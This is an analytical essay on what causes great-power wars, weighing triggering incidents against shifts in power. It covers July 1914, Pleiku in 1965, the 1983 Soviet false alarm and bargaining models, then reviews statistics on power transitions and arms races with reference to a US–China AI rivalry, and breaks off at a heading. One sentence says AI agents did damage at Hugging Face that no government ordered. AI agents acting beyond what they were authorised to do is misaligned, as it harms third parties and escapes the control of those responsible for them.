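A government can fear a rival's growing power for years without attacking it. For decades before 1914, German generals called for a preventive war, and Bismarck and his successors refused, as Jack Levy recounts in his chapter on the July crisis in Goertz and Levy. But within six weeks of an assassination in Sarajevo, Germany was fighting Russia, France and Britain. If fear explains the war, we still need to explain what the assassination added.

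A triggering event can do four things. It can give a government a pretext for something it already wants to do. It can change what leaders believe, as Sputnik did. It can start military or political processes that are hard to stop. It can also cause harm that nobody intended. The same event often does more than one of these. The difference matters for the counterfactual test, because removing a pretext only delays a decision until another pretext appears, while removing an event that changed leaders' beliefs could prevent the decision.

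### A pretext and a false alarm

On 7 February 1965 Viet Cong guerrillas attacked an American base near Pleiku, in the highlands of South Vietnam, killing eight Americans and wounding more than a hundred. Within hours President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam. In March he began a bombing campaign that lasted more than three years.

Johnson's officials had wanted to bomb the North for some time before the guerrillas attacked Pleiku. The New York Times, summarising the Pentagon Papers (the Defense Department's secret history of the war), dated the planning for open war to the spring of 1964. In January 1965 Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told Johnson that he faced certain defeat unless he used force decisively or put everything into negotiation. Bundy was visiting South Vietnam when the guerrillas struck. His memo, *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's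 Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, proposed "a policy of sustained reprisal", which the United States would justify by the whole Viet Cong campaign in the South. That justification did not depend on Pleiku in particular. Bundy later compared Pleikus to streetcars, meaning that if this one had not come along, another soon would have.

The attack may still have mattered more than Bundy's joke implies. Johnson had been putting off the final decisions, and the deaths of American soldiers may have led him to make them. Nine days later, Bundy was still trying to establish how firmly the president had decided. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1965), he told Johnson that supporters of continuing action against the North saw it as "a major watershed decision", and he treated whether to announce it as a separate question. Johnson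 kept the details from the public. According to historians whose views are summarised in *President Johnson Authorizes the Bombing of North Vietnam*, he feared that talk of a wider war would endanger his domestic reforms. So Pleiku gave him a public reason for the first strikes, but he offered little explanation for the longer campaign that followed.

A false alarm in 1983 shows that an event can be dangerous without serving anyone's plans. On 26 September, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month with 269 people aboard. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The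 usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

It is hard to say how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. The event was unrelated to any change in the balance of power, although such a warning is more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack.

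### The race that eased and the one that didn't

The best-known arms race before 1914 was at sea. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge the Royal Navy. After 1906 both countries built *dreadnoughts*, a faster and more heavily armed type of battleship, and Britain built more. By 1912 Germany was shifting spending back to the army, and tension eased even though talks that year produced no naval treaty. British warships were on a friendly visit to the German port of Kiel when news arrived of the assassination in Sarajevo. To anyone judging by the naval race alone, the worst danger would have seemed over.

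Berlin was more afraid of Russia. Under its "Great Program", Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. It was also improving its railways, and German planners expected it to finish by about 1917. This threatened the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany would fight a two-front war by defeating France before Russia could assemble its forces. Meanwhile, Germany's only great-power ally, Austria-Hungary, was growing weaker. In terms of Fearon's model, Germany was the declining state, and 1917 was roughly when its chance of winning would drop.

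The easing of the naval race may even have made the crisis of 1914 more dangerous. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, believed relations with Germany had improved over the previous three years. Levy lists this belief among the reasons Grey did not threaten Germany clearly. Grey hoped a conciliatory approach would produce a settlement, as it had during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13.

### What each government wanted

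In July 1914 most European leaders could see four possible outcomes. Serbia could make large concessions and keep the peace. Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia alone in a local war. The fighting could spread to Russia, Germany and France, making it a continental war, or Britain could join as well, making it a world war. Levy ranks these outcomes for each government as follows:

| Government | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
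|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Germany | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Russia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| Serbia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war | Continental war |
| Britain | Negotiated peace | Local war | Unsettled | Unsettled |

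All six preferred a negotiated peace to a world war, yet they ended up in a world war, in large part because the local war that Vienna and Berlin wanted was the outcome Russia could least accept. Russian leaders expected to lose their influence in the Balkans and their standing as a great power if Austria crushed Serbia while Russia stood by.

Historians disagree most about Germany. Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that a continental war was Germany's first choice, because its leaders wanted to fight Russia before 1917. If they are right, Sarajevo was a pretext, much as Pleiku was. An older school holds that Germany preferred peace to a continental war and blundered into one. Levy takes a position between them, arguing that German leaders hoped a quick Austrian victory would break up the partnership of Russia, France and Britain at less risk than a larger war, but were willing to accept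 the larger war if it came.

### From the assassination to general war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. An accomplice had already failed to kill the archduke that morning, and Princip got his chance only because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him.

Leaders in Vienna already believed that they had to break Serbia's hold on the loyalties of the empire's Serbs and Croats, and that this would take a war. The assassination gave them a justification that other monarchies would respect. It also removed Franz Ferdinand, who had argued against war with Serbia. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised its support, known as the "blank cheque". Levy considers that support a necessary condition for the war, since Austrian leaders would not have risked facing Russia alone.

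A pretext loses value with time. German leaders urged Austria to strike quickly, while Europe was still outraged by the assassination, but Austria did not send Serbia an ultimatum until 23 July. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war until 14 July, and many soldiers were on leave for the harvest until 21 or 22 July. Austria also wanted the French president to leave St Petersburg first, so that he and the Russians could not coordinate their response. By then sympathy for Austria had faded, and the ultimatum was so harsh that Austria began to look like the aggressor. Serbia accepted most of the terms, but Austria declared war on 28 July, although its army could not invade until 12 August.

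German leaders based their policy on the belief that Britain would stay out, at least at first. On 29 July the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, reported a warning from Grey that Britain could not stand aside if France was drawn in. In the early hours of 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept mediation and to occupy only Belgrade, the Serbian capital. He hinted that Germany might abandon Austria rather than follow it into a world war.

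If a single telegram could reverse German policy, beliefs mattered a great deal. But Marc Trachtenberg argues that Bethmann was reacting to news of Russian mobilisation, and Copeland thinks he was only pretending to want peace. Levy uses the wording of the telegrams to answer Trachtenberg. Bethmann had described the Russian step as "far from meaning war", and he stopped trying to shift the blame onto Russia only after the news from London. This is good evidence against Trachtenberg's reading but weaker evidence against Copeland's, because a chancellor who was pretending to want peace would have sent much the same telegrams.

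Levy thinks that if Grey had warned Germany before Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, or perhaps as late as 27 July, Germany would have restrained Austria and the war would not have come that summer. Grey had little room to do so because about three-quarters of the Liberal members of the cabinet opposed British involvement, and on 27 July five ministers threatened to resign over it. But he gave Germany an informal warning on 29 July without cabinet approval, so he could have given one earlier.

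By that time the armies were moving. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, thought he could mobilise against Austria alone to apply pressure. He did not know that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the railways and leave Russia unable to mobilise properly against Germany for months. The army's chief of staff, who had held the post for only five months, failed to warn him. The Germans also misled him when their foreign secretary told the British and French ambassadors on 27 July that Germany would not mobilise if Russia mobilised only in the south. When the generals explained the problem, the tsar ordered general mobilisation for 31 July.

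Germany's plan left even less room for delay. Its army had to capture the Belgian city of Liège, with its forts and railway lines, before it could invade France, so German troops had to enter Belgium as part of mobilising. Bethmann learned only on 31 July that this had to happen by the third day of mobilisation. The invasion of neutral Belgium then persuaded most of the reluctant British ministers to support war, and Britain joined the fighting, as German leaders had most feared.

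These processes were hard but not impossible to stop. Russia could have waited for several days without harming Serbia. Waiting would even have helped Russia, because Austria could send 12 of its 52 divisions to either Serbia or the Russian front, and could not quickly bring them back once they had gone to Serbia. Germany could have pressed Austria harder to halt in Belgrade. Instead, while Bethmann was urging restraint, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was telling his Austrian counterpart to press on with mobilisation. The Austrian general complained, "Who actually rules in Berlin, Bethmann or Moltke?" Bethmann withdrew his pressure on the evening of 30 July.

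Some historians therefore blame the war on the mobilisation plans. Levy considers this an exaggeration, because the plans grew out of governments' long-standing alliances and beliefs about warfare.

### Whether war would have come anyway

The British historian F. H. Hinsley thought that if the crisis over Sarajevo had not started a great war, another crisis soon would have. Richard Ned Lebow argues against this view in another chapter of Goertz and Levy. He traces the war to three largely separate developments: Russia's growing power alarmed Germany, Austria-Hungary was in trouble at home, and Russia had domestic problems and had recently suffered diplomatic humiliations. These developments coincided for only about two years. If the archduke's driver had kept to the planned route, Lebow argues, the danger might have passed. By 1916 or 1917 Germany could no longer have hoped to defeat France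 and then Russia, so it would have adopted a more defensive strategy and behaved more cautiously.

Lebow also argues that the particular incident mattered. The Sarajevo assassination met several political and psychological requirements at once for the leaders in Vienna and Berlin, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that another provocation would have done so.

William Thompson, who worked with Colaresi on rivalry, sees 1914 as a *system accident*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. In 1914 the parts were the many rivalries between European states, several of which became entangled at about the same time. Thompson gives chance a smaller role than Lebow does. Nobody could have predicted which incident would spread or when, but with so many rivalries under way, incidents like the assassination were likely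 to keep happening.

Levy accepts most of Lebow's analysis but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that German leaders would have agreed that by 1917 they would no longer be able to win, so they would have found another opportunity before then. He thinks their fear of decline is probably the most important reason why a general war broke out in 1914 and not during the crises of 1905, 1908, 1911 or 1912–13. This comparison is his best evidence, because the triggers were similar but the level of fear differed. It isn't a clean test, since other things had changed as well. For instance, Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909, and its leaders were determined not to do so again.

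Levy is probably too confident about the missing three years. On his own account, German leaders needed an incident that would make Austria willing to fight. They also needed Russia to look like the aggressor, so that German socialists would support the war and Britain might stay out. A quarrel over Morocco, like those of 1905 and 1911, would not have met these conditions, so suitable pretexts were rarer than the incidents Bundy compared to streetcars. There were three major Balkan crises in the ten years to 1914, and two of them passed without a general war. At that rate, the chance of at least one more crisis in the next three years was around 60 or 65 per cent. German leaders could have tried to create one, but they would still have needed Austria's cooperation.

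The evidence from 1914 best fits the view that a shift in power determines how governments read an event. German leaders saw the assassination in Sarajevo as an opportunity because they feared Russia. Without the assassination, Germany might have gone to war out of the same fear in 1915 or 1916, or it might have adapted to its decline.

### Accidental wars and unpredictable ones

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars don't happen by accident, and that governments choose to fight because they expect to do better that way than by keeping the peace. Often they expect this because the two sides disagree about which is stronger. In his view, governments intend to go to war, but they don't intend a long and costly one, or their own defeat. He also pointed out that incidents like those blamed for wars are common in peacetime and usually don't lead to war.

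July 1914 partly supports the view that wars are deliberate, since every government that entered the war decided to do so. But Austria chose war with Serbia and ended up also fighting Russia, France and Britain. Levy argues that saying leaders did or did not want war means little unless we also specify what else they could have done and what they would have given up by doing it. An accident can also cause a deliberate decision, as it would have if Soviet leaders had launched their missiles in September 1983 after sunlight on clouds set off a false missile warning.

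Blainey's argument is about war and applies less well to sabotage. Governments have to order armies to march, but software can do damage that no government ordered, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If a similar group of agents broke into a Chinese ministry, nobody in Washington would have chosen the attack, but Beijing would still have to choose a response and might not believe the attack was an accident.

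The political scientist Erik Gartzke starts from the premise that governments act rationally but reaches a different conclusion. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) builds on Fearon's bargaining argument. Two states can adjust a deal to anything they both know, so only something that a state doesn't know can make it demand too much and end up in a war. If the governments couldn't foresee the war, a researcher with the same information couldn't either. Gartzke argues that we can identify the states that might fight, but that predicting which of their crises will end in war is little better than guessing.

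Fearon's $100 game can illustrate this, with one change. War still costs player A $20, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. By Gartzke's original reasoning, A should demand $75, which would leave B indifferent between peace and war if its cost were the average, $25. B would then fight whenever its cost was below $25, which is half the time.

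Coletta and Gartzke acknowledged in *Testing War in the Error Term* (2003) that this reasoning contained an error. War is costly for A too, so A should demand less. Its best demand is $65, and B then fights only if war would cost it less than $15, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If war would cost A $40 instead of $20, A should demand only $55, and the chance of war falls to 10 per cent. A still can't tell whether the B it faces will fight, but the odds depend on how costly war would be. The correction also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't predict what share of crises will end in war without knowing those costs.

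Structural causes can therefore change the odds of war across many crises even if the outcome of a single crisis is unpredictable. Gartzke's argument is also mainly about wars that arise from uncertainty, not from commitment problems. He replies that preventive wars, which arise from commitment problems, should be rare. Like Leventoğlu and Slantchev, he points out that fighting does not remove the distrust behind such a war. The war would have to continue until one side was exhausted, and he thinks that prospect should deter both sides. This may be right when leaders foresee a long war, but German leaders in 1914 expected a short one.

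Britain's behaviour that July is good evidence for his main claim. Wishful thinking does not fully explain Germany's mistake about British neutrality, because French and Russian leaders, who badly wanted British help, were also unsure of getting it. Grey didn't know either whether Britain would fight, and as late as 1 August the cabinet refused to send the army to France. Britain had not yet made the decision that Berlin most needed to know about, so no spy could have discovered it.

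### A simple model of incident risk

If nobody can say which incident will escalate, we can treat each one as having a probability of doing so. Suppose n serious incidents occur in a year and each has a probability q of leading to a given level of confrontation, such as a military crisis. The chance that none of them escalates is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − q)^n

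A government might also attack without any incident. If the yearly probability of a deliberate attack is a, and it is independent of the incidents, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)^n

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the United States and China. The last column assumes that a is 2 per cent.

| Incidents per year (n) | Chance that each escalates (q) | Risk from incidents | Total risk |
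|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| 0 | – | 0% | 2.0% |

With four incidents a year, increasing q, the chance that any one incident escalates, from 1 to 5 per cent raises the yearly risk of escalation from 3.9 to 18.5 per cent. Halving the number of incidents then cuts the risk to 9.8 per cent, still more than twice the original figure. Over ten years with four incidents a year, the chance of at least one escalation is about 33 per cent if q is 1 per cent and about 87 per cent if it is 5 per cent.

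The competing explanations of confrontation imply different things about these numbers. If structure drives confrontation, most of the risk comes from a. If triggers drive it, most of the risk comes from n, and q is about the same in calm and tense periods. If a shift in power determines how governments read events, q rises when a government fears that it is falling behind. In that case, a country could have the same number of incidents two years in a row but face several times the danger in the second year.

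The model treats incidents as independent, but real ones are not. A crisis can make the next one more dangerous, as Russia's retreat over Bosnia did, or it can frighten both governments into being more careful. Colaresi and Thompson find that researchers on rivalry and on protracted conflict use different concepts but both emphasise historical context. That emphasis is a reason not to treat q as constant. Estimating q from history would also be hard. Europe had five major crises between 1905 and 1914, one of which became a world war, but five cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

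The formula also works badly for pretexts. If a government has decided to act and is waiting for an excuse, q is close to 100 per cent for any suitable incident. Reducing such incidents from four a year to two would lengthen the average wait from three months to six, and a government in a hurry might create one.

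## What the statistics on power transitions, arms races and crises show

The five European crises of 1905 to 1914 are too few to show how often a crisis turns into war, so political scientists have assembled records of thousands of disputes. The standard collection, the Correlates of War project, lists interstate wars since 1816 and a much larger number of *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers check whether disputes became wars more often when power was shifting or when both sides were arming.

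These records cover only the two highest levels of confrontation, military crisis and war. They exclude export bans on chips and usually exclude cyberattacks.

### How the data measure power

Most of these studies measure power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which covers population, industry and military forces, according to an article in *Peace and Conflict Studies* (2014). The index averages a country's share of the world total on six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with a tenth of the world total on every measure scores 0.1.

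This index could easily miss a lead in technology. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which gives it about 0.09 points, more than ten times what the United States gets from steel. By this measure China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when few people would have called it the stronger power. A lead in AI would affect the index only through the inputs to AI, such as military spending and electricity. If a government raised its share of world military spending by three percentage points to pay for an AI programme, its score would rise by 0.005, whether or not the AI worked. A data centre's electricity counts the same as an aluminium smelter's. Steel and soldiers matter in a long war, but the index is of little use for judging a rivalry in which the feared advantage is software.

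### Overtaking and war

A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested Organski's theory of power transitions in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by national product and compared how fast the dominant state and its challenger grew. War followed in about half of the cases where a challenger overtook the leader. They concluded that overtaking was necessary for war between the leading contenders.

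Levy reviews this research in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020) and rejects that conclusion, because the political scientist Steve Chan has identified numerous great-power wars without a transition. Levy agrees with Chan that transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but adds that such a factor can still raise the risk a great deal.

The theory's supporters also disagree about timing. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but he and Kugler later found that it attacked afterwards. A 2000 book from the same research programme reported that the risk rises before the overtaking and falls after it. They agree only that war comes after "parity", which they define as the point when the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the leader's power. If the challenger grows one percentage point a year faster than the leader, it takes about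 22 years to get from there to equality, so the theory doesn't narrow the danger to a particular decade.

Organski thought that only a dissatisfied challenger was dangerous, but dissatisfaction is hard to measure. Lemke and Werner, in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), used extraordinary military build-ups as a sign of dissatisfaction. They found that war between contenders became significantly more likely when the two were near parity and the challenger's build-up exceeded the leader's. The result held for major powers and for a group of minor ones. But a state may also arm because it expects an attack, and its build-up would then be misread as dissatisfaction. The measure also overlaps with those used in studies of arms races, so the same build-up can be counted as evidence for two theories.

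Lemke (2002) later found that parity and dissatisfaction were also linked to war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, although the strength of the link varied. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, gives a reason to doubt that parity itself caused the conflict. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters, as when an empire breaks up. Neighbours that formed at the same time develop under similar conditions, so they have similar capabilities, and they may also have other reasons to quarrel. When Gibler accounted for the conditions in which states were founded, the link between parity and the start of disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link at all between parity and war.

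Gibler's result is a serious problem for Organski's theory but a smaller one for Fearon's, in which the danger comes from a change in the balance of power and can arise whatever the balance is. Gibler also finds that differences in capability hardly change over time. If so, the data contain few large shifts to learn from.

### Allison's sixteen cases

The most quoted statistic in this field is that 12 of 16 power transitions since about 1500 ended in war. It comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, whose 2017 book *Destined for War* popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap". The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes all 16 cases, in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. In one of the four cases that did not end in war, Portugal and Spain avoided it by dividing their overseas claims in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494.

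The project's rules for selecting cases are loose. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project relied on leading historians' judgements of which states were rising and ruling, "as conventionally defined", and counted a conflict as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. *Resources and Methodology* also notes that there is no agreed measure of national power. A New York University team that re-examined the project objected that it never formally defined "rising" and "ruling". Without formal definitions, the case file could treat the Habsburgs as the rising power against France from 1519 and as the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire from 1526, while the first contest was still going on.

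The cases also vary widely in length. The Ottoman case covers wars from 1526 to 1699 but counts as a single "war". Two states with a 1 per cent chance of going to war each year would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one war over those 173 years. War between great powers was common for much of this period. Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, count 64 wars with a major power on each side between 1495 and 1975, or one every seven and a half years. Long rivalries would often have included a war even if shifts in power had no effect on the risk of war.

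Allison's project can't show whether transitions make war more likely, because it doesn't compare these 16 rivalries with others in which power stayed stable. Only six of the 95 interstate wars since 1816 meet its criteria, so most wars need some other explanation.

*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) compares Allison's method to picking out the most aggressive men in a bar and using their fights to predict how often any two strong men will fight. Allison's project selects states that were already challenging each other, so its results are weak evidence about states whose relative power merely changed. Hanania also points to 14 further cases that the project was considering, seven of which ended in war. Adding them to the original 16 cases, 12 of which ended in war, gives 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent. If the true chance of war were one in two, 12 or more wars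 in 16 cases would occur about 4 per cent of the time, and 19 or more in 30 about 10 per cent of the time, so the longer list no longer passes the usual 5 per cent test. However, the project's second phase includes regional contests and lesser powers, so the longer list answers a broader question.

The Belfer Center replies that its cases are free of selection bias because it tried to include every one. That defence works only if the rule for what counts as a case is clear enough for two researchers to draw up the same list. Allison has also said he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not build a data set for statisticians. Yet he wrote in The Atlantic that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China was "more likely than not".

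The same 16 cases fit other explanations. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* sorts them by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. A split at least this lopsided would turn up by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so the 16 cases can't establish the alliance explanation either.

Chan worries that such research could help cause war, because officials who believe that power transitions lead to war may treat a rising rival in ways that provoke one. Allison briefed National Security Council staff in April 2017.

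### Whether states attack ahead of a shift

Fearon's theory concerns what leaders expect, which records of past power do not show. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, then used the forecasts to estimate its chance of winning a later war. States with better prospects were more likely to have a war started against them. Of the studies here, this comes closest to testing the preventive motive, but a researcher's forecast may differ from what a government believed. The two would have differed a lot in 1960, when American officials expected far more Soviet missiles than appeared.

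A simpler test uses the change in power that followed as a stand-in for the change governments expected. In *Commitment Problems*, Williams studies pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were close together or included a major power. He measures a shift by comparing the ratio of their CINC scores in one year with the ratio in the next. If one state's score rises from 0.10 to 0.12 while the other's stays the same, the first ratio is 83 per cent of the second, and the shift is 0.17. The average shift is only 0.08.

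Williams finds that disputes are more common when larger shifts in capability are coming. The link is statistically significant, but he considers its practical effect negligible. The test is crude because it covers shifts only one year ahead and doesn't identify which state was declining. Disputes may also cause the shifts, since a dispute that begins in January can change both countries' military spending by the following year.

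Average effects may hide the cases that matter most. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are more dangerous than probable, moderate ones, and that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. The paper presents evidence for the second claim, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, but not for the first. The first claim would apply to a sudden, overwhelming lead in AI, which would be an improbable and extreme shift.

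The data may also understate the importance of the preventive motive. When the threat of attack deters a state from a visible build-up, neither a shift in power nor a war is recorded. Monteiro also argues that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Such a war would be recorded as an attack without a shift in power, so it would seem to contradict the theory of preventive war even though the theory explains it.

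### Arms races and how coding changes the result

Michael Wallace found in 1979 that 23 of the 28 serious disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with three of the other 71. To identify arms races, he multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, smoothed over time, so that the result would be high only when both were arming fast. But a very rapid build-up by one side could make up for a slow one by the other. For example, growth of 30 per cent and 3 per cent gives about the same product as growth of 9.5 per cent on each side.

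Paul Diehl could not reproduce the result in 1983, and the link almost vanished when he recoded the disputes. Wallace had never published his measure. He had also divided the world wars into many pairs of states and counted each pair separately. One of his cases was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way. Miller (2025) sets these results beside a later one by Susan Sample, and adds a re-analysis of his own that he wrote as an exercise for students:

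| Analysis | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

These researchers analyzed their tables with a chi-squared test, which compares each count with the number expected if arms races made no difference. In Sample's table, 53 of the 257 disputes followed an arms race, so we would expect about 6.4 of the 31 wars to have followed one, but 14 did. For each of the table's four cells, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. The four results add up to 13.0. Chance alone would produce a total at least that large about three times in 10,000.

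Diehl's table gives a chi-squared value of 1.06, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about three times in ten. His 13 arms races are too few to show that arms races have no effect, though researchers often cite him as having found none. Disputes that followed an arms race escalated almost as often in his data as in Sample's. If he had found the same proportions in four times as many disputes, the value would have been 4.2, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. Wallace's result is the outlier, and the other three are compatible with an escalation rate two or three times as high after an arms race as without one.

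*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes and found a significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination. Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Sample also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl recorded as ending peacefully were between states that fought each other within five years. But a longer window captures more wars among all states, so this supports her case only if states that weren't racing fought less often over the same five years.

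Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, pointed out that nearly all of this research concerned major powers, and then tested minor states. Miller's data cover 2,324 confrontations between rivals of all sizes. He counts a mutual build-up only if it began before the confrontation and was still going on, and he counts a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died. He is still adjusting his measure of build-ups and warns against using it uncritically. His test also treats each pair of states as a separate case, so one large war can count several times.

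None of these tables supports the old maxim that preparing for war preserves peace. But they can't refute it either, because they cover only disputes that occurred, and so miss any case where arms frightened a rival into avoiding one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison got around this problem in a 2005 study, which Miller used as the model for his own. They looked for arms races between established rivals whether or not a dispute followed, and found that the races made both disputes and war more likely.

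### Rivals that arm because they expect war

States arm when they already expect to fight, so a war that follows an arms race might have happened without it. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking researchers to find out whether arms races cause war directly, contribute to it indirectly, or merely accompany it.

An invented example shows how misleading the raw rates could be. Of 100 disputes, 20 are over vital interests and 80 over minor ones. Vital disputes become wars 40 per cent of the time and minor ones 6 per cent of the time, whether or not an arms race came first. Arms races precede 15 of the vital disputes and 10 of the minor ones. On average, 26 per cent of the 25 disputes that follow an arms race will become wars, compared with 8 per cent of the other 75. These percentages match Sample's, even though arms races have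 no effect on the risk of war in this example.

Researchers can compare similar disputes by controlling for the issue at stake, but only if they can measure how much each government cared about it. For AI, this means that a race between Washington and Beijing in spending and chips would be a warning sign of conflict even if the race did not cause conflict. These tables don't establish whether slowing the race would reduce the danger.

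### Events that start crises

There are fewer statistics on triggers. The main source is the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the end of the First World War. It counts a government as being in crisis when its leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. For each government, it records the event that led its leaders to this view. These events include verbal threats, political acts, economic measures, troop movements and violent attacks.

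Another of its categories, external change, includes a rival's new weapon. A sudden change in capability can therefore count as a trigger in the data. An AI model's release is hard to classify for the same reason, since it can be both a change in capability and a trigger.

The project starts from crises, so it can show what triggered them but not how often similar events triggered none. Suppose 100 of 10,000 violent incidents started crises, as did ten of 50 economic measures. Each economic measure would have been 20 times as likely to start a crisis, but the project's data would show only that violent incidents started ten times as many.

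Gokce found that in about 40 per cent of militarised disputes between 1993 and 2001, the first recorded act was the use of force, with no earlier threat or show of strength. Theories of escalation usually assume that states make threats before they use force, which would give diplomats time to intervene. Many of these disputes were probably small, however, since a few shots fired across a border are enough to count as a militarised dispute.

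In *The Steps to War* (2008), Paul Senese and John Vasquez found that war becomes more likely as two states quarrel over territory, form alliances with outsiders, arm against each other and go through repeated disputes. In Vasquez's view, each step increases mistrust and strengthens hardliners at home, which makes the next step easier. If he is right, the chance that an incident escalates depends partly on the incidents before it, so an early crisis that ends peacefully may still make a later one more likely to escalate. But two states with a serious quarrel will also have more disputes, so the number of disputes may partly measure how bad the quarrel already was.

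### Nuclear weapons and the long peace

Wars between great powers are rare and have become rarer. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average over five centuries at about one a decade, with only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. The possible exception is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, but China's standing as a great power was then open to dispute. If the old average still applied, the chance of eight decades without such a war would have been about one in 3,000. Even at the pace of 1900 to 1945, with three wars in 45 years, it would have been about one in 200. Something has almost certainly changed, so counts dominated by earlier centuries probably overstate the present risk of war.

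Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, which fits Powell's result that no shift in power justifies a war that would destroy half of what the states are fighting over. But Hanania notes that over the same decades countries also became richer, leaders could communicate faster, and satellites made military strength easier to see. The statistics can't separate one cause from another. In Hanania's enlarged list, only one of the seven transitions since the middle of the twentieth century led to war. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they include Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, when its supposed rivals were its allies.

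We also can't infer much about sabotage and economic coercion from the decline in war. The New York University team suggests measuring the quality of relations between two states rather than whether they went to war. This measure would suit the rivalry over AI better but would require a new data set.

### Why the record gives no percentage split

The statistics support a few modest conclusions about the relative weight of capability shifts and triggering incidents. Excluding Wallace's figures, disputes after an arms race became wars two or three times as often as other disputes, but roughly three-quarters of the disputes after an arms race did not become wars. This pattern fits the view that conditions between two states determine how dangerous an incident is, although it would also appear if rivals armed because they expected war. Historians find preventive reasoning in many decisions for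 war, as Levy notes, but about half of the overtakings that Organski and Kugler studied passed without war.

One way to estimate the share of wars that arms races caused is to suppose that disputes after an arms race had escalated only as often as other disputes, then count how many fewer wars there would have been. Arms races account for 84 per cent of the wars in Wallace's table on this basis, 31 per cent in Sample's, 12 per cent in Diehl's and 6 per cent in Miller's. Miller's figure is low mainly because so few of the confrontations in that table followed a mutual build-up. The estimate depends on which disputes a researcher includes, and all four figures assume that arms races are a cause and not a symptom.

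Better data would not solve the problem, because causes that reinforce each other have no fixed shares. Suppose the yearly chance of a military crisis between two states were as follows:

| | No serious incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state fears being overtaken | 1% | 2% |
| One state fears being overtaken | 3% | 12% |

Together, the fear and the incident raise the risk by 11 points, from 1 to 12 per cent. The fear accounts for two of those points (18 per cent of the increase) if we add it first, and ten (91 per cent) if we add it after the incident, so its share depends on the order we choose.

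## The United States and China since 2018: which events changed policy

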